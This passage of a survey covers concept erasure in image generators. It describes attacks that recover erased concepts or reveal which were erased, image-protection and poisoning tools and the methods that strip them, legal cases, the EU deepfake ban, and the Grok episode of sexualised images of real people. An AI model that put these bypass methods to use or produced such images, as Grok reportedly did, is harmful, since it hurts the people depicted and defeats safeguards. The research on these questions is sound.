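The table shows how often a classifier recognised the target, and how often it recognised unrelated concepts that the model should still draw:

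| Method | Plain prompt | Learned embedding | Half-made picture (10 steps) | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4% | 71% | 62% | 22% | 75% |
| ESD-x | 4% | 66% | 55% | 31% | 71% |
| RECE | 4% | 58% | 45% | 13% | 72% |
| ESD-u | 1% | 32% | 37% | 28% | 70% |
| Task vectors | 2% | 6% | 6% | 11% | 60% |
| STEREO | 0% | 6% | 21% | 1% | 53% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3% | 3% | 52% |

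With plain prompts, the methods look almost equally good. The other tests separate them into a group that mostly steers the model away from the target (UCE, ESD and RECE) and a group that seems to destroy much of the target but also damages other concepts. General damage does not fully explain the second group's low figures. After gradient ascent, the model was about 70% as good at unrelated concepts as it was after UCE. If damage were the only difference, a learned embedding should have recovered the target about 50% of the time, but it did so only 0.6% of the time.

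The methods do not divide cleanly into groups. STEREO resisted learned embeddings but still completed one in five of the partly generated pictures. RECE produced the target in only 7% of pictures under UnlearnDiffAtk, so a developer who ran only that attack would have put it in the wrong group.

The masked pictures are harder to interpret. The classifier recognised the target in 62% to 69% of them for every method, but it was given the whole picture, including the unmasked four-fifths. CLIP scores for the filled square alone are more useful. They were 29.5 for the original model, 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO. Task vectors, which had resisted learned embeddings, scored 25.9 and still filled in a recognisable *Starry Night*.

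Avoidance may be enough for a hosted service that accepts only text. But if a service lets users fill in or rework uploaded pictures, they can run something close to two of these tests.

### Starting noise that reproduces an erased picture

Another way to look for a concept is to search for starting noise that leads to it. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024) inverted pictures of six erased concepts into noise and had the erased models generate from it. The models reproduced the pictures closely for all nine erasure methods tested, with a typical pixel error of about 6% of the brightness range or less.

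A model might reproduce a picture from very strange noise that would never occur by chance, so they also measured how likely the noise was. For a grid z of d random numbers, the negative log-likelihood is

$$-\log p(z)=\frac d2\log 2\pi+\frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2}$$

In Stable Diffusion, where the noise consists of 16,384 numbers, ordinary random noise scores about 23,250, give or take 90. The noise recovered for one church picture scored 23,050, which is only slightly unusual. Across all the methods, the noise for pictures of erased concepts was often about as far from ordinary noise as the noise for everyday photographs, and never more than 2.5 times as far.

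This test is weaker than it sounds because the formula depends on z only through its length. A grid that plainly showed the outline of a church would pass if its numbers had the right overall size. The starting noise also contains exactly as many numbers as the compressed picture, so it has room for the whole picture.

Rusanovsky and colleagues cut the church picture into small squares, shuffled them and inverted the result. The model partly reproduced this scrambled picture, which nobody would say it had learned, but the pixel error was about three times as large and the noise scored 23,890, far outside the normal range. This shows that their method distinguishes natural pictures from scrambled ones, but not that it distinguishes remembered concepts from forgotten ones.

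Rusanovsky and colleagues gave the model the picture's caption during inversion. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA*, used an empty prompt, so that any knowledge they found could not depend on words. Running one step backwards means solving

$$z_t=a_t\,z_{t-1}+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$$

where a_t and b_t depend only on the step. The unknown z_t appears on both sides. Ordinary inversion gets around this by using the noise prediction for z_{t−1} instead, but without a prompt the small errors add up until the erased style is lost. TINA adjusts z_t until the two sides agree. It regenerated concepts erased with leading methods, and Xiang and colleagues concluded that this "proves that current methods merely obscure concepts".

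Five months later, the same group reported a serious problem with this conclusion in *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). An unconstrained search can make even a network with random weights reproduce the target. Such a network has learned nothing, so the picture must have come from the search.

TINA+ rules out many of these false paths by checking the size of the numbers along the way. Since z_t = α_t z + σ_t ε, the average square of the numbers in z_t should be about

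$$\alpha_t^2\,\overline{z^2}+\sigma_t^2$$

where the bar marks the average over the clean picture's latent. False paths fall far below this value, and TINA+ penalises them. It also starts the search from a picture with some noise already mixed in, because the steps with the least noise are the most fragile. Xiang and colleagues report that these changes suppress false reconstructions in random networks while still recovering erased concepts.

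That makes TINA+ a better test, but a random network is a weak control. People use inversion to edit their own photographs, including ones of faces and pets that the model never saw in training. So a network that can draw animals in general might reproduce a picture of an unfamiliar animal without having a concept of that animal.

### Adding features back

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, intervened inside the network instead. Their method, SAE-Audit, uses sparse autoencoders, as SAeUron does. It compares prompts that differ only in the target, such as "a photo of a cat on a busy city sidewalk" and the same prompt with a dog, and finds features that respond to the target in the original model but much less in the erased one. It takes ten features at each of three places in the U-Net and adds the original model's average response back during generation:

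$$h'=h+\alpha\,v$$

Here h is the erased model's activation, v the direction built from the ten features and α the strength. The same v applies at every position and every step. The researchers tested it on kinds of scene that they had not used to find the features or choose the strength, and only where the erased model had not drawn the target by itself. The table shows how often a detector then found the target:

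| Concept | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | SPEED | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 71% | 48% | 59% | 74% | 77% |
| Cat | 74% | 10% | 76% | 72% | 62% |
| Spider-Man | 24% | 4% | 55% | – | 3% |
| Seurat's style | 94% | 55% | 78% | – | 91% |
| Van Gogh's style | 12% | 0% | 15% | – | – |
| Monet's style | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A dash means the erasure failed too often with plain prompts to be worth testing. Adding random features of the same strength brought these concepts back in at most 6% of pictures.

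The figures probably overstate the effect, because for each case they come from whichever of two ways of choosing the three places gave the better test result. When Shi and colleagues rebuilt the test for cats and UCE and settled every choice before generating new scenes, the detector found cats in only 7 of 48 pictures, compared with none for random features. Detectors also respond to texture. When "a pointillist painting" was offered as an alternative label, the detector identified 19% of the ESD-x pictures as Seurat instead of 94%, although it still identified 75% of the original model's pictures as Seurat. However, three human raters recognised a cat in 12 of 20 pictures from the cat and UCE test, compared with 2 for random features.

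The ten features brought back Monet's style in 0% of pictures, but a simpler direction, the average difference between the activations with and without the style, brought it back in 88% of pictures from the ESD-u model. The 0% therefore does not show that the style is gone, since the ten features probably failed to capture it.

Shi and colleagues also used the direction for cats with prompts that asked for dogs. Cats appeared in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 2 of 40 without the direction, so the added direction evidently supplies the request for a cat. They therefore describe their result as responsiveness to information from the original model, and leave open how much the erased model has retained.

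### Finding out what a developer erased

An erased model can also give away which concepts its developer removed, even if it never draws them. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, introduced TRACER in October 2026. It compares the erased weights with the public original and looks for words whose embeddings explain the difference ΔW. In simplified form, the score of a word with embedding x of length 1 is

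$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{\lVert\Delta W\,x\rVert^2}{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2}$$

In the earlier two-number example, UCE moved the target (1, 0) to (0, 1) and preserved (0.6, 0.8). The target scores 0.64 and the anchor 0.36, while the neighbour at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.08 and the preserved concept scores zero. TRACER picks the highest-scoring word, then the word that explains most of what is left, and stops when no remaining word stands out.

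One test identifies erased objects within seconds, without generating a picture. Across 12 erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, it almost always identified exactly the right set. Its lowest rate was 94%, for five objects erased with ESD and ten erased with ConceptPrune. Comparing pictures from the original and edited models was much less reliable. Even when given the number of targets, which was five, this approach found only 16% of those erased with ESD.

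TRACER detects the edit but doesn't show whether the model can still draw a church. The practical risk is to privacy, because if a developer erases people at their request, anyone with both the original and edited weights may be able to recover their names.

### Which findings survive the objection

A test that feeds in information from the original model, or from pictures of the target, may create the concept it seems to reveal. How serious this problem is depends on how much information the test feeds in.

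Tests that add only random noise are the least open to the objection that the test itself supplied the concept, because the noise contains no information about it. Lu and colleagues replaced the usual sampler, which adds no noise after the start, with DDPM, a standard sampler that does. Churches, the erased concept, appeared in 13% of pictures for ESD-u, 17% for UCE and 20% for ESD-x, so these models could still draw them. A version of the test that tries 24 settings and keeps the best result is weaker evidence about how easily a concept returns, because it gives the model many chances. When Shi and colleagues repeated that version, the default setting brought back the target in 4% of cases and the best of the 24 settings in 39%.

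Learned embeddings are also fairly good evidence that the concept is still in the model. An embedding has 768 numbers, too few to hold a detailed picture, and it has to work with many different starting noises. The same procedure recovered 71% for UCE and less than 1% for gradient ascent, so the result depends heavily on the model.

Half-made pictures contain much more information, but the same input again gave very different results, 62% and 3%. The comparison is not quite fair, because gradient ascent trains a model to make wrong predictions for pictures of the target, so its model may do worse than one that had never seen a church. SAE-Audit falls in between. A direction that is the same at every position cannot contain the layout of a cat, so when a whole cat appears, the erased model's own layers must have supplied its shape. Inversion from noise is the weakest evidence, and without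 TINA+'s constraint it shows almost nothing.

UCE edits only the key and value matrices and leaves about 98% of the U-Net's weights unchanged, so whatever those weights store about the look of a church is still there. We can conclude this without a test, and the same is true for other methods that edit only these matrices.

It does not apply to STEREO or gradient ascent, whose low recovery rates leave the question open. To settle it, researchers would need to train one model with the concept and another without it, erase the concept from the first, and run the same tests on both. If the tests recovered the concept no more often from the erased model than from the other, they would give no reason to think that anything was left. Pham and colleagues' comparison of two digit generators shows that such a control is feasible on a small scale.

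## Artists' styles: erasure, mimicry and protective image changes

Researchers often test style erasure on Van Gogh, but the people who ask for it are mostly living artists who sell their work. Pictures by the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski appeared in training data with his name in the captions, so anyone could imitate him by adding his name to a prompt. A Reddit user imitated the American artist Hollie Mengert differently, by fine-tuning a model on her pictures, and shared the model publicly.

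*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes both cases and reports a survey of more than 1,100 artists. Of these, 97% expected imitation by AI to make some artists' jobs less secure, and 24% thought AI art had already affected their own. When shown imitations of 23 artists, 77% called them successful or very successful. Professional artists shared the survey within their own groups, so people who were already worried may have been more likely to answer.

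Many respondents also objected that companies had taken their pictures without asking or paying. Erasing an artist's name from a finished model deals with the imitations but not with this complaint, because the model has already learned from the pictures.

Copyright protects an artist's pictures but not the style they are painted in, so someone may paint a new dragon in Rutkowski's style but may not copy one of his dragons. Defenders of this rule point out that artists have always learned by imitation, and that courts would struggle to decide who owned a way of painting light. Artists reply that a human imitator needs years to learn a style, whereas fine-tuning a model takes about 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. That is an argument for changing the law, but under the present law artists have to sue over the copying of their pictures for training, or over outputs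 that resemble particular works.

Developers have offered artists three things:

- Opt-outs: Stability AI let artists withdraw pictures from the training of Stable Diffusion 3, and OpenAI introduced an opt-out form with DALL-E 3. An opt-out affects only future models, and copies that other people have posted may stay in the data.
- Name blocking: OpenAI designed DALL-E 3 to decline requests for the style of a living artist. This is cheap, but a user can describe the style instead, and it only works on a service the company controls.
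- Erasure: the developer changes the weights, so the protection also covers people who download the model, although a small LoRA can bring a style back.

Opt-outs are the most disputed of these. Asking permission for each of billions of pictures is hardly practical, but opt-outs leave artists to withdraw pictures they never offered for training.

### Where the court cases stand

None of the main US cases against image generators has reached a ruling on fair use, the exception that allows some unlicensed copying. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the market for the original.

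The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists sued in January 2023. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), they have copyright claims against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway, and claims under the Lanham Act, the US trademark law, against Midjourney alone. On 29 September 2027 Judge William Orrick will consider whether the artists can represent a wider class and whether he can decide any claims without a trial. The hearing had been due in November 2026, and Orrick wrote that he does "not expect to grant any further continuances". The case has no trial date.

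The artists also wanted help from Ben Zhao, one of the creators of the protection tool Glaze. Zhao can still testify, but Orrick (2025), in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, upheld a ruling that he may not see the companies' highly confidential material because he has released tools meant to disrupt their products.

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. have a claim that depends less on style. They accuse Midjourney of training on their copyrighted images and letting users generate characters such as Yoda and Bart Simpson, and copyright can protect a character. Midjourney claims fair use. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reports that the company wants the studios to reveal how they use AI themselves. Midjourney argues that if the studios also train on other people's work, this is evidence that the industry regards the practice as fair.

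In September 2026 a magistrate judge approved a procedure for handing over Midjourney's training data. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that the company must give the studios' lawyers a full copy of the pictures, videos and captions used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. The studios' experts could then search the models' output for copies of training pictures. Outsiders can do this only for models whose training data is public.

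Midjourney has also asked the court to reject the claim that it contributed to infringement by its users. It cites a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limited internet providers' liability for what their customers do. The studios answer that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The motion was still pending in October.

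Getty Images, which licenses photographs, is suing Stability AI in Britain and the United States. The British case tested whether a model's weights can themselves be an illegal copy. Getty dropped its claim about training because it couldn't prove that the training took place in the UK. It argued instead that Stability AI had imported an "infringing copy", Stable Diffusion. Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc*, explains that the judge accepted in November 2025 that software can count as an "article" under copyright law, but held that the model was not an infringing copy because it had never contained Getty's pictures. The judge described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". Getty won only a limited trademark claim, over generated pictures that showed its watermarks.

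This ruling is weak guidance for cases about memorised images. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, Getty did not claim that the model stored copies of its works. It argued that making the weights would have infringed copyright if Stability AI had done it in Britain, and that this was enough for its claim. Tobitt (2025) reports that a High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point, citing "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. According to *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Judgments there often follow weeks or months after a hearing. If Getty wins, erasing a style or a watermark from a finished model probably wouldn't help the developer, because the claim concerns how the weights were made.

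In the US case, the judge denied most of Stability AI's motion to dismiss in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News April 26 2026* (2026). The schedule in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025) puts the jury trial in January 2028.

### Why a style is hard to erase

People agree much less on whether a picture is in an artist's style than on whether it contains a church, because a style is a combination of colours, textures, shapes and habits that may each occur elsewhere. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) cites work by Somepalli and colleagues showing that two pictures can be similar in style without being similar in meaning. This is a problem for methods that use text embeddings to choose which artists to preserve, because the names closest to "Van Gogh" in a text encoder may belong to painters who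 appear in similar captions rather than those whose pictures look most like his.

Erasing one artist's style can therefore damage a generator's ability to imitate related artists without the developer noticing. Some of the damage EraseBench found among similar artists may be unavoidable. If two painters both use thick, swirling brushstrokes, a developer can't remove everything that makes one recognisable and leave the other untouched. The developer has to decide whether the prompt "a stormy fantasy landscape in warm light" should still work after Rutkowski's name stops working, because better training can't settle that.

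Users can also ask for a style without naming the artist. If Van Gogh's style has been erased, for example, they can ask for *The Starry Night* or describe his brushwork and palette. Training the erasure on more prompts covers more of these requests, but it also raises the risk of erasing techniques that many artists share.

Erasure has little to remove for most living artists. Shan and colleagues point out that prompting with an artist's name works when the artist is well known and has many pictures online, but can fail for others. Someone who wants to imitate a less famous artist fine-tunes a model on that artist's pictures. Erasing the name beforehand would not prevent this, so artists also need a way to protect the pictures themselves.

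### Judging whether a style is gone

Human ratings of an artist's real works set a useful upper limit for judging imitations. In the original test of ESD, even real works scored only 3.85 out of 5. The model's imitations before erasure scored about three-quarters of the way from the erased model's pictures to the real works. They would have seemed less convincing if the test had assumed that real works would score 5.

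Classifiers are cheaper but less reliable. Since the classifier with 129 styles recognised only 68% of the original model's pictures, a rate of 20% after an erasure would mean that roughly 30% of the recognisable cases survived. Results also depend on the available labels. When "a pointillist painting" was added as an option, the detector no longer classified most of the apparent Seurats that researchers had recovered from one erased model as his.

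Shan and colleagues also built an automatic score that uses CLIP to check a picture's genre. Genre is much broader than personal style, so such a score can miss the difference between two impressionists. The researchers regard direct feedback from professional artists as the only reliable measure.

Who should judge the images depends on the harm a developer wants to prevent. Some artists in the survey could spot differences between originals and imitations on close inspection but doubted that the public would. If the harm is lost commissions, ordinary buyers' opinions matter more than artists'. A developer can show judges real works, pictures from the original and erased models, and pictures from prompts that never mention the artist, without telling them which is which. The last set of pictures shows how often judges see the style by chance.

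### How Glaze changes a picture

Glaze is a free program that adds a protective perturbation to a picture before the artist publishes it. Latent diffusion models learn from latents, not from the pictures themselves. Glaze exploits this by making a change that people hardly notice but that can move the picture's latent a long way.

The artist's program first makes a version x_T of the picture x in a clearly different style, for example by turning a realistic portrait into a cubist one. It then looks for a small change δ that gives the original picture similar features:

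$$\min_\delta\;\lVert\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x_T)\rVert_2^2\qquad\text{with}\qquad\text{visible change}(\delta)\le p$$

Φ is the encoder and p is the limit on visible change. Suppose the encoder gives (1, 0) for the artist's real style and (0, 1) for the cubist one. Within the limit, the program might move the picture's features to (0.4, 0.7), which is closer to cubism than to the original. A model that trains on many such pictures connects the artist's name with these features, so it draws in a different style when a user asks for the artist's. Raising p would bring the features closer to (0, 1) but make the change easier to see.

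In surveys by Shan and colleagues, 92% of artists found the protective changes small enough not to reduce the value of their work, and 93% rated the protection successful. The researchers also report that the protection had success rates above 85% against several attempts to get around it.

More surprisingly, 87.2% still rated the protection successful when the artist had protected only a quarter of the pictures. In the example, the average of three unprotected pictures and one protected picture would be (0.85, 0.18), very close to the real style. A network does not have to learn a simple average, though, and some raters may have counted poor picture quality as successful protection. Most working artists have old, unprotected pictures online, so independent researchers should test this result again.

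Mist, another tool, also targets the encoder. FastProtect prepares perturbations in advance to reduce the computation needed for each picture.

### Nightshade and concept poisoning

While Glaze protects one artist's style, Nightshade, from the same research group, corrupts what the whole model learns about a word. Someone takes an accurately captioned picture of a dog and adds a perturbation that gives it the features of a cat. The picture still looks like a dog to a person, so anyone checking the caption finds nothing wrong. A model trained on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when users ask for dogs.

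The number of poisoned pictures can be small compared with the whole training set, because they compete only with pictures whose captions contain the relevant word. For example, if 10,000 pictures in a set of 5.8 billion have captions that mention a certain kind of castle, and 1,000 of those 10,000 are poisoned, the poisoned pictures make up one in 5.8 million of the whole set but one in ten of the castle pictures.

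Nightshade is meant to encourage companies to pay for pictures by making it risky to scrape them without permission. It protects an individual artist less directly than Glaze does, and it also affects people who use the model for unrelated purposes. Supporters can answer that a company avoids the damage if it trains only on pictures it has permission to use.

### Protecting photographs of faces

The same idea works on photographs. Anti-DreamBooth is meant to stop someone from training a model on a person's photographs and generating fake ones. It targets the noise prediction instead of the encoder:

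$$\max_\delta\;\mathbb{E}\left\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t(x+\delta),t)\right\rVert_2^2\qquad\text{with }\delta\text{ small}$$

Here z_t(x + δ) is the noisy latent of the protected photograph. The expression is the ordinary training loss, which training lowers by changing the model's weights. Anti-DreamBooth changes the photograph to raise this loss. A model trained on the protected photographs should then learn distorted patterns and be unable to draw a convincing face.

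PhotoGuard protects photographs against editing, which a generator can do without being trained on them. A user might upload a photograph of two people and ask a generator to put them in a different scene. PhotoGuard's simpler version perturbs the photograph so that its latent moves towards that of an unrelated picture, such as a plain grey one, and the editing program starts with little information about the people. Another version, which needs more computation, runs the editing steps and adjusts the perturbation until the finished edit looks wrong. People can use these tools only on photographs they publish themselves, but friends, newspapers and employers may have published others.

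### Tests of the protections

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth against someone who wants to imitate an artist and has only protected pictures. They chose five historical and five contemporary artists and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 pictures by each. Before training, they tried to weaken the perturbations in four ways:

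- Gaussian noising adds a little random noise to each picture, which partly drowns out the perturbation.
- DiffPure has a second generator, here SDXL, redraw the picture with small changes.
- Noisy Upscaling adds noise and then runs a ready-made program that enlarges pictures and has learned to clean up such noise.
- IMPRESS++ uses the model's weights to search for a cleaner version of the picture, and also changes how the fine-tuned model generates images.

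The first three need no access to the weights of the model that learns the style, so they also work on a company's fine-tuning service.

The researchers then used 10 prompts per artist and showed paid raters pairs of pictures, one from a model trained on treated, protected art and one from a model trained on unprotected art. Raters said which looked better and, separately, which captured the style better. If the protection had no remaining effect, each model's pictures should win half the time. Hönig and colleagues conclude that people can easily bypass all three tools, and that the best imitations were indistinguishable in quality from those based on unprotected art.

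Glaze also performed much worse than its creators had reported even when no one tried to remove it. Hönig and colleagues found this just by switching to a different, widely available fine-tuning script. This is perhaps their most worrying finding, because an artist cannot know which script an imitator will choose.

Glaze's creators had tested a similar attack, which compressed pictures as JPEG files and then enlarged them, and found that the protection held. Hönig and colleagues found that the enlarging program made the compression errors more visible. Adding random noise instead of compressing the pictures worked much better, because the program had trained on noisy pictures. A protection that withstands one attack can therefore fail against a slightly different one. Similarly, a model with a style erased can resist one method of searching for prompts but not another.

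The two groups also disagree about evidence. Shan and colleagues had criticised IMPRESS, the method on which IMPRESS++ builds, because its creators relied on automatic scores and it worked poorly for contemporary artists. Hönig and colleagues addressed both objections in their 2024 study by using human raters and including contemporary artists. But most of the raters were not artists, because most artists the researchers approached were reluctant to help expose weaknesses in tools they relied on. Hönig and colleagues argue that non-artists' opinions matter anyway, since non-artists may be the ones who buy the pictures.

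The main test used Glaze 1.1.1. Hönig and colleagues found that updates to Glaze and Mist released after the study were similarly ineffective. They told the tools' creators about the attacks before publishing, and the Glaze team responded with version 2.1, designed to resist those attacks. The 2024 results therefore don't measure how well version 2.1 works, especially against attacks its creators did not anticipate.

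LightShed takes a more general approach. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), which applied it to pictures treated with Glaze, Nightshade or both, describes it as a learned system that detects protected pictures and reconstructs the perturbation. Once a program has an estimate of the perturbation, it can subtract it:

$$\hat x=\tilde x-\hat\delta$$

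where x̃ is the protected picture and δ̂ the estimate. The better the estimate, the closer x̂ comes to the artist's original.

Anyone who can run a protection tool can collect training data for such a system by protecting their own pictures and keeping the originals. Keeping the tool's code secret does not prevent this. Hönig and colleagues used the released Windows version of Glaze without access to its code.

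A detector can help the artist if a company uses it to leave protected pictures out of its training data, which is what an opt-out was supposed to achieve. But the company or an imitator harms the artist if it removes the protective changes and trains on the pictures.

### A published picture can't be updated

Artists can't update the protection on a picture that other people have already downloaded. Replacing the copy on a website with one protected by the latest version of Glaze protects future downloads, but an imitator can keep the old file and wait for a better way to remove its protection. Artists therefore have to choose a protection without knowing which models, scripts and cleaning methods will exist later.

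If there were a 30% chance each year that someone published a way to remove a particular protection, that protection would have a 17% chance of lasting five years (0.7⁵). An imitator needs to succeed only once, and can then train a LoRA and share it with people who know nothing about cleaning pictures. Hönig and colleagues therefore consider the weakness inherent in this kind of protection, and don't expect better perturbations to fix it.

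Glaze can still stop imitators who train on whatever they download, and using it requires little more than some computing time. But artists may rely on it too much. In the survey by Shan and colleagues, about half of the artists who posted work online had removed some of it or expected to, even though many thought this would hurt their careers. An artist who keeps a picture online only because Glaze protects it should assume that someone will eventually be able to train on it.

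## Real people, sexual images and child abuse imagery

European law now makes the companies that supply image generators responsible for preventing sexual images of real people, whereas artists mostly have to protect their own pictures. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material.

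### What the EU ban requires

Almost any capable image generator could produce such pictures if someone tried hard enough. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, therefore limits it to two cases. A company may not offer a system if

- its purpose is to make this material, as with the "nudifier" apps that undress people in photographs; or
- the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get it "without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it and to correct reported misuse.

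An organisation that merely uses a system breaks the ban only if it does so in order to make such material.

The regulation's introduction lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. The list doesn't include concept erasure but allows other measures. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material being generated, even when users try to bypass them in foreseeable ways.

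For adults, the ban covers realistic pictures of exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. It does not cover cartoons, pictures of invented people, or pictures of real people in swimwear.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) notes that for small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the limit is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €140,000.

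The test is vague in two places that matter for concept erasure. It sets no acceptable failure rate, so a developer who finds no forbidden pictures in 3,000 attempts can't know whether a regulator would accept that. It also doesn't define a significant technical modification, which could mean anything from deleting a safety checker to retraining the model. If regulators count only retraining as significant, developers of open-weight models will need safeguards in the weights themselves.

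Leaving the test open has advantages, since attacks improve quickly and developers could train their models to pass a fixed set of test prompts. But the uncertainty is a burden for developers who can't update a model after release. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) reports that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse, because this would hold back research and favour large companies. The regulation partly addresses this concern, since corrective measures only have to be reasonable for the way a developer released the system. According to Köver, anyone who deliberately removes an open model's safeguards is responsible for the result, which counts as a new system.

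Governments also disagreed about whether to add the ban to this law. In comments published by the Council of the EU, Finland objected that new prohibitions would delay the law and make it less predictable, while Ireland supported the ban.

National authorities enforce most of the ban. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency does this, and Köver reports that it has received more than 40 new posts for its AI work. The European Commission is responsible for systems built into very large platforms. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how nudification apps reach users through their services. Stanciuc also writes that the ban covers anyone who uses such an app. However, the AI Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional use,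 so someone who makes these pictures privately is probably subject to criminal law instead.

### The Grok episode

The case that drew most attention to the problem involved a general chatbot. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. Around New Year 2026, users asked it to undress women and children in photographs or put them in bikinis, and the account posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million pictures from the account in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Three groups estimated how many were sexual:

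| Source | Period | Pictures analysed | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 1–7 January | 525,000 | At least 41% showed women in a sexualised way, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million in total; 101 of the 20,000 were sexualised pictures of children |
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |

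The figures in the last row come from Bouchaud, in *Grok Unleashed*, and a vision model estimated the ages.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from its 101 pictures of children that Grok had made more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, calls all of these pictures child sexual abuse material, but the centre used a wider category that included swimwear and underwear. The EU's new ban would not cover many of the pictures of adults that caused the outcry, because they showed people in bikinis with no intimate parts exposed.

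On 8 January, X limited Grok's image generation on its platform to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of pictures. The following week it said that nobody could use Grok's X account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's own app and website continued to make sexual pictures in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit pictures were still on the platform.

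Vergnolle attributes the failure to organisation as well as technology. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its services every year, but none of its three reports covered Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

Regulators have moved slowly. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission, the Irish and British data protection authorities and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, each opened formal investigations into sexualised AI images. The Commission's case was still undecided in early December. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that its case opened on 12 January and was still open in October, when Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10%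 of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

### US law and xAI's challenge

The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It therefore applies mainly after someone has made and shared a picture.

Minnesota went further with a law that took effect on 1 August 2026. It bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic pictures of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photograph. Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

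xAI sued in July, arguing that the law violates the constitutional right to free speech. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in September. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* gives the main reasons: xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed, and it had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. On 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while the appeal continues, in a single sentence without reasons. Neither decision settles whether a state may ban such tools.

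According to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), xAI says Grok's image tool has "rigorous protections" against sexualised pictures of real people, while Minnesota says such tools generate a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material. xAI has also begun suing users who it says got around its blocks. Lawsuits may discourage people from searching for prompts that evade safeguards, but only if the company can identify them, which it usually can't when they run a model on their own computers.

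### Protecting a named person

If a singer or politician asks a developer to stop a generator from depicting them, the easiest measure is to block their name in prompts. This works for ordinary users, but someone looking for a way around the block can try nicknames, misspellings or a description, such as the person's best-known role. Blocking a name can also affect other people who share it.

Erasing a person's identity from the weights, as MACE did for a hundred celebrities, still applies when people download the model, but later fine-tuning can bring the face back. A tool like TRACER could reveal who was erased, and a person who asked for erasure because of sexual deepfakes may not want that known.

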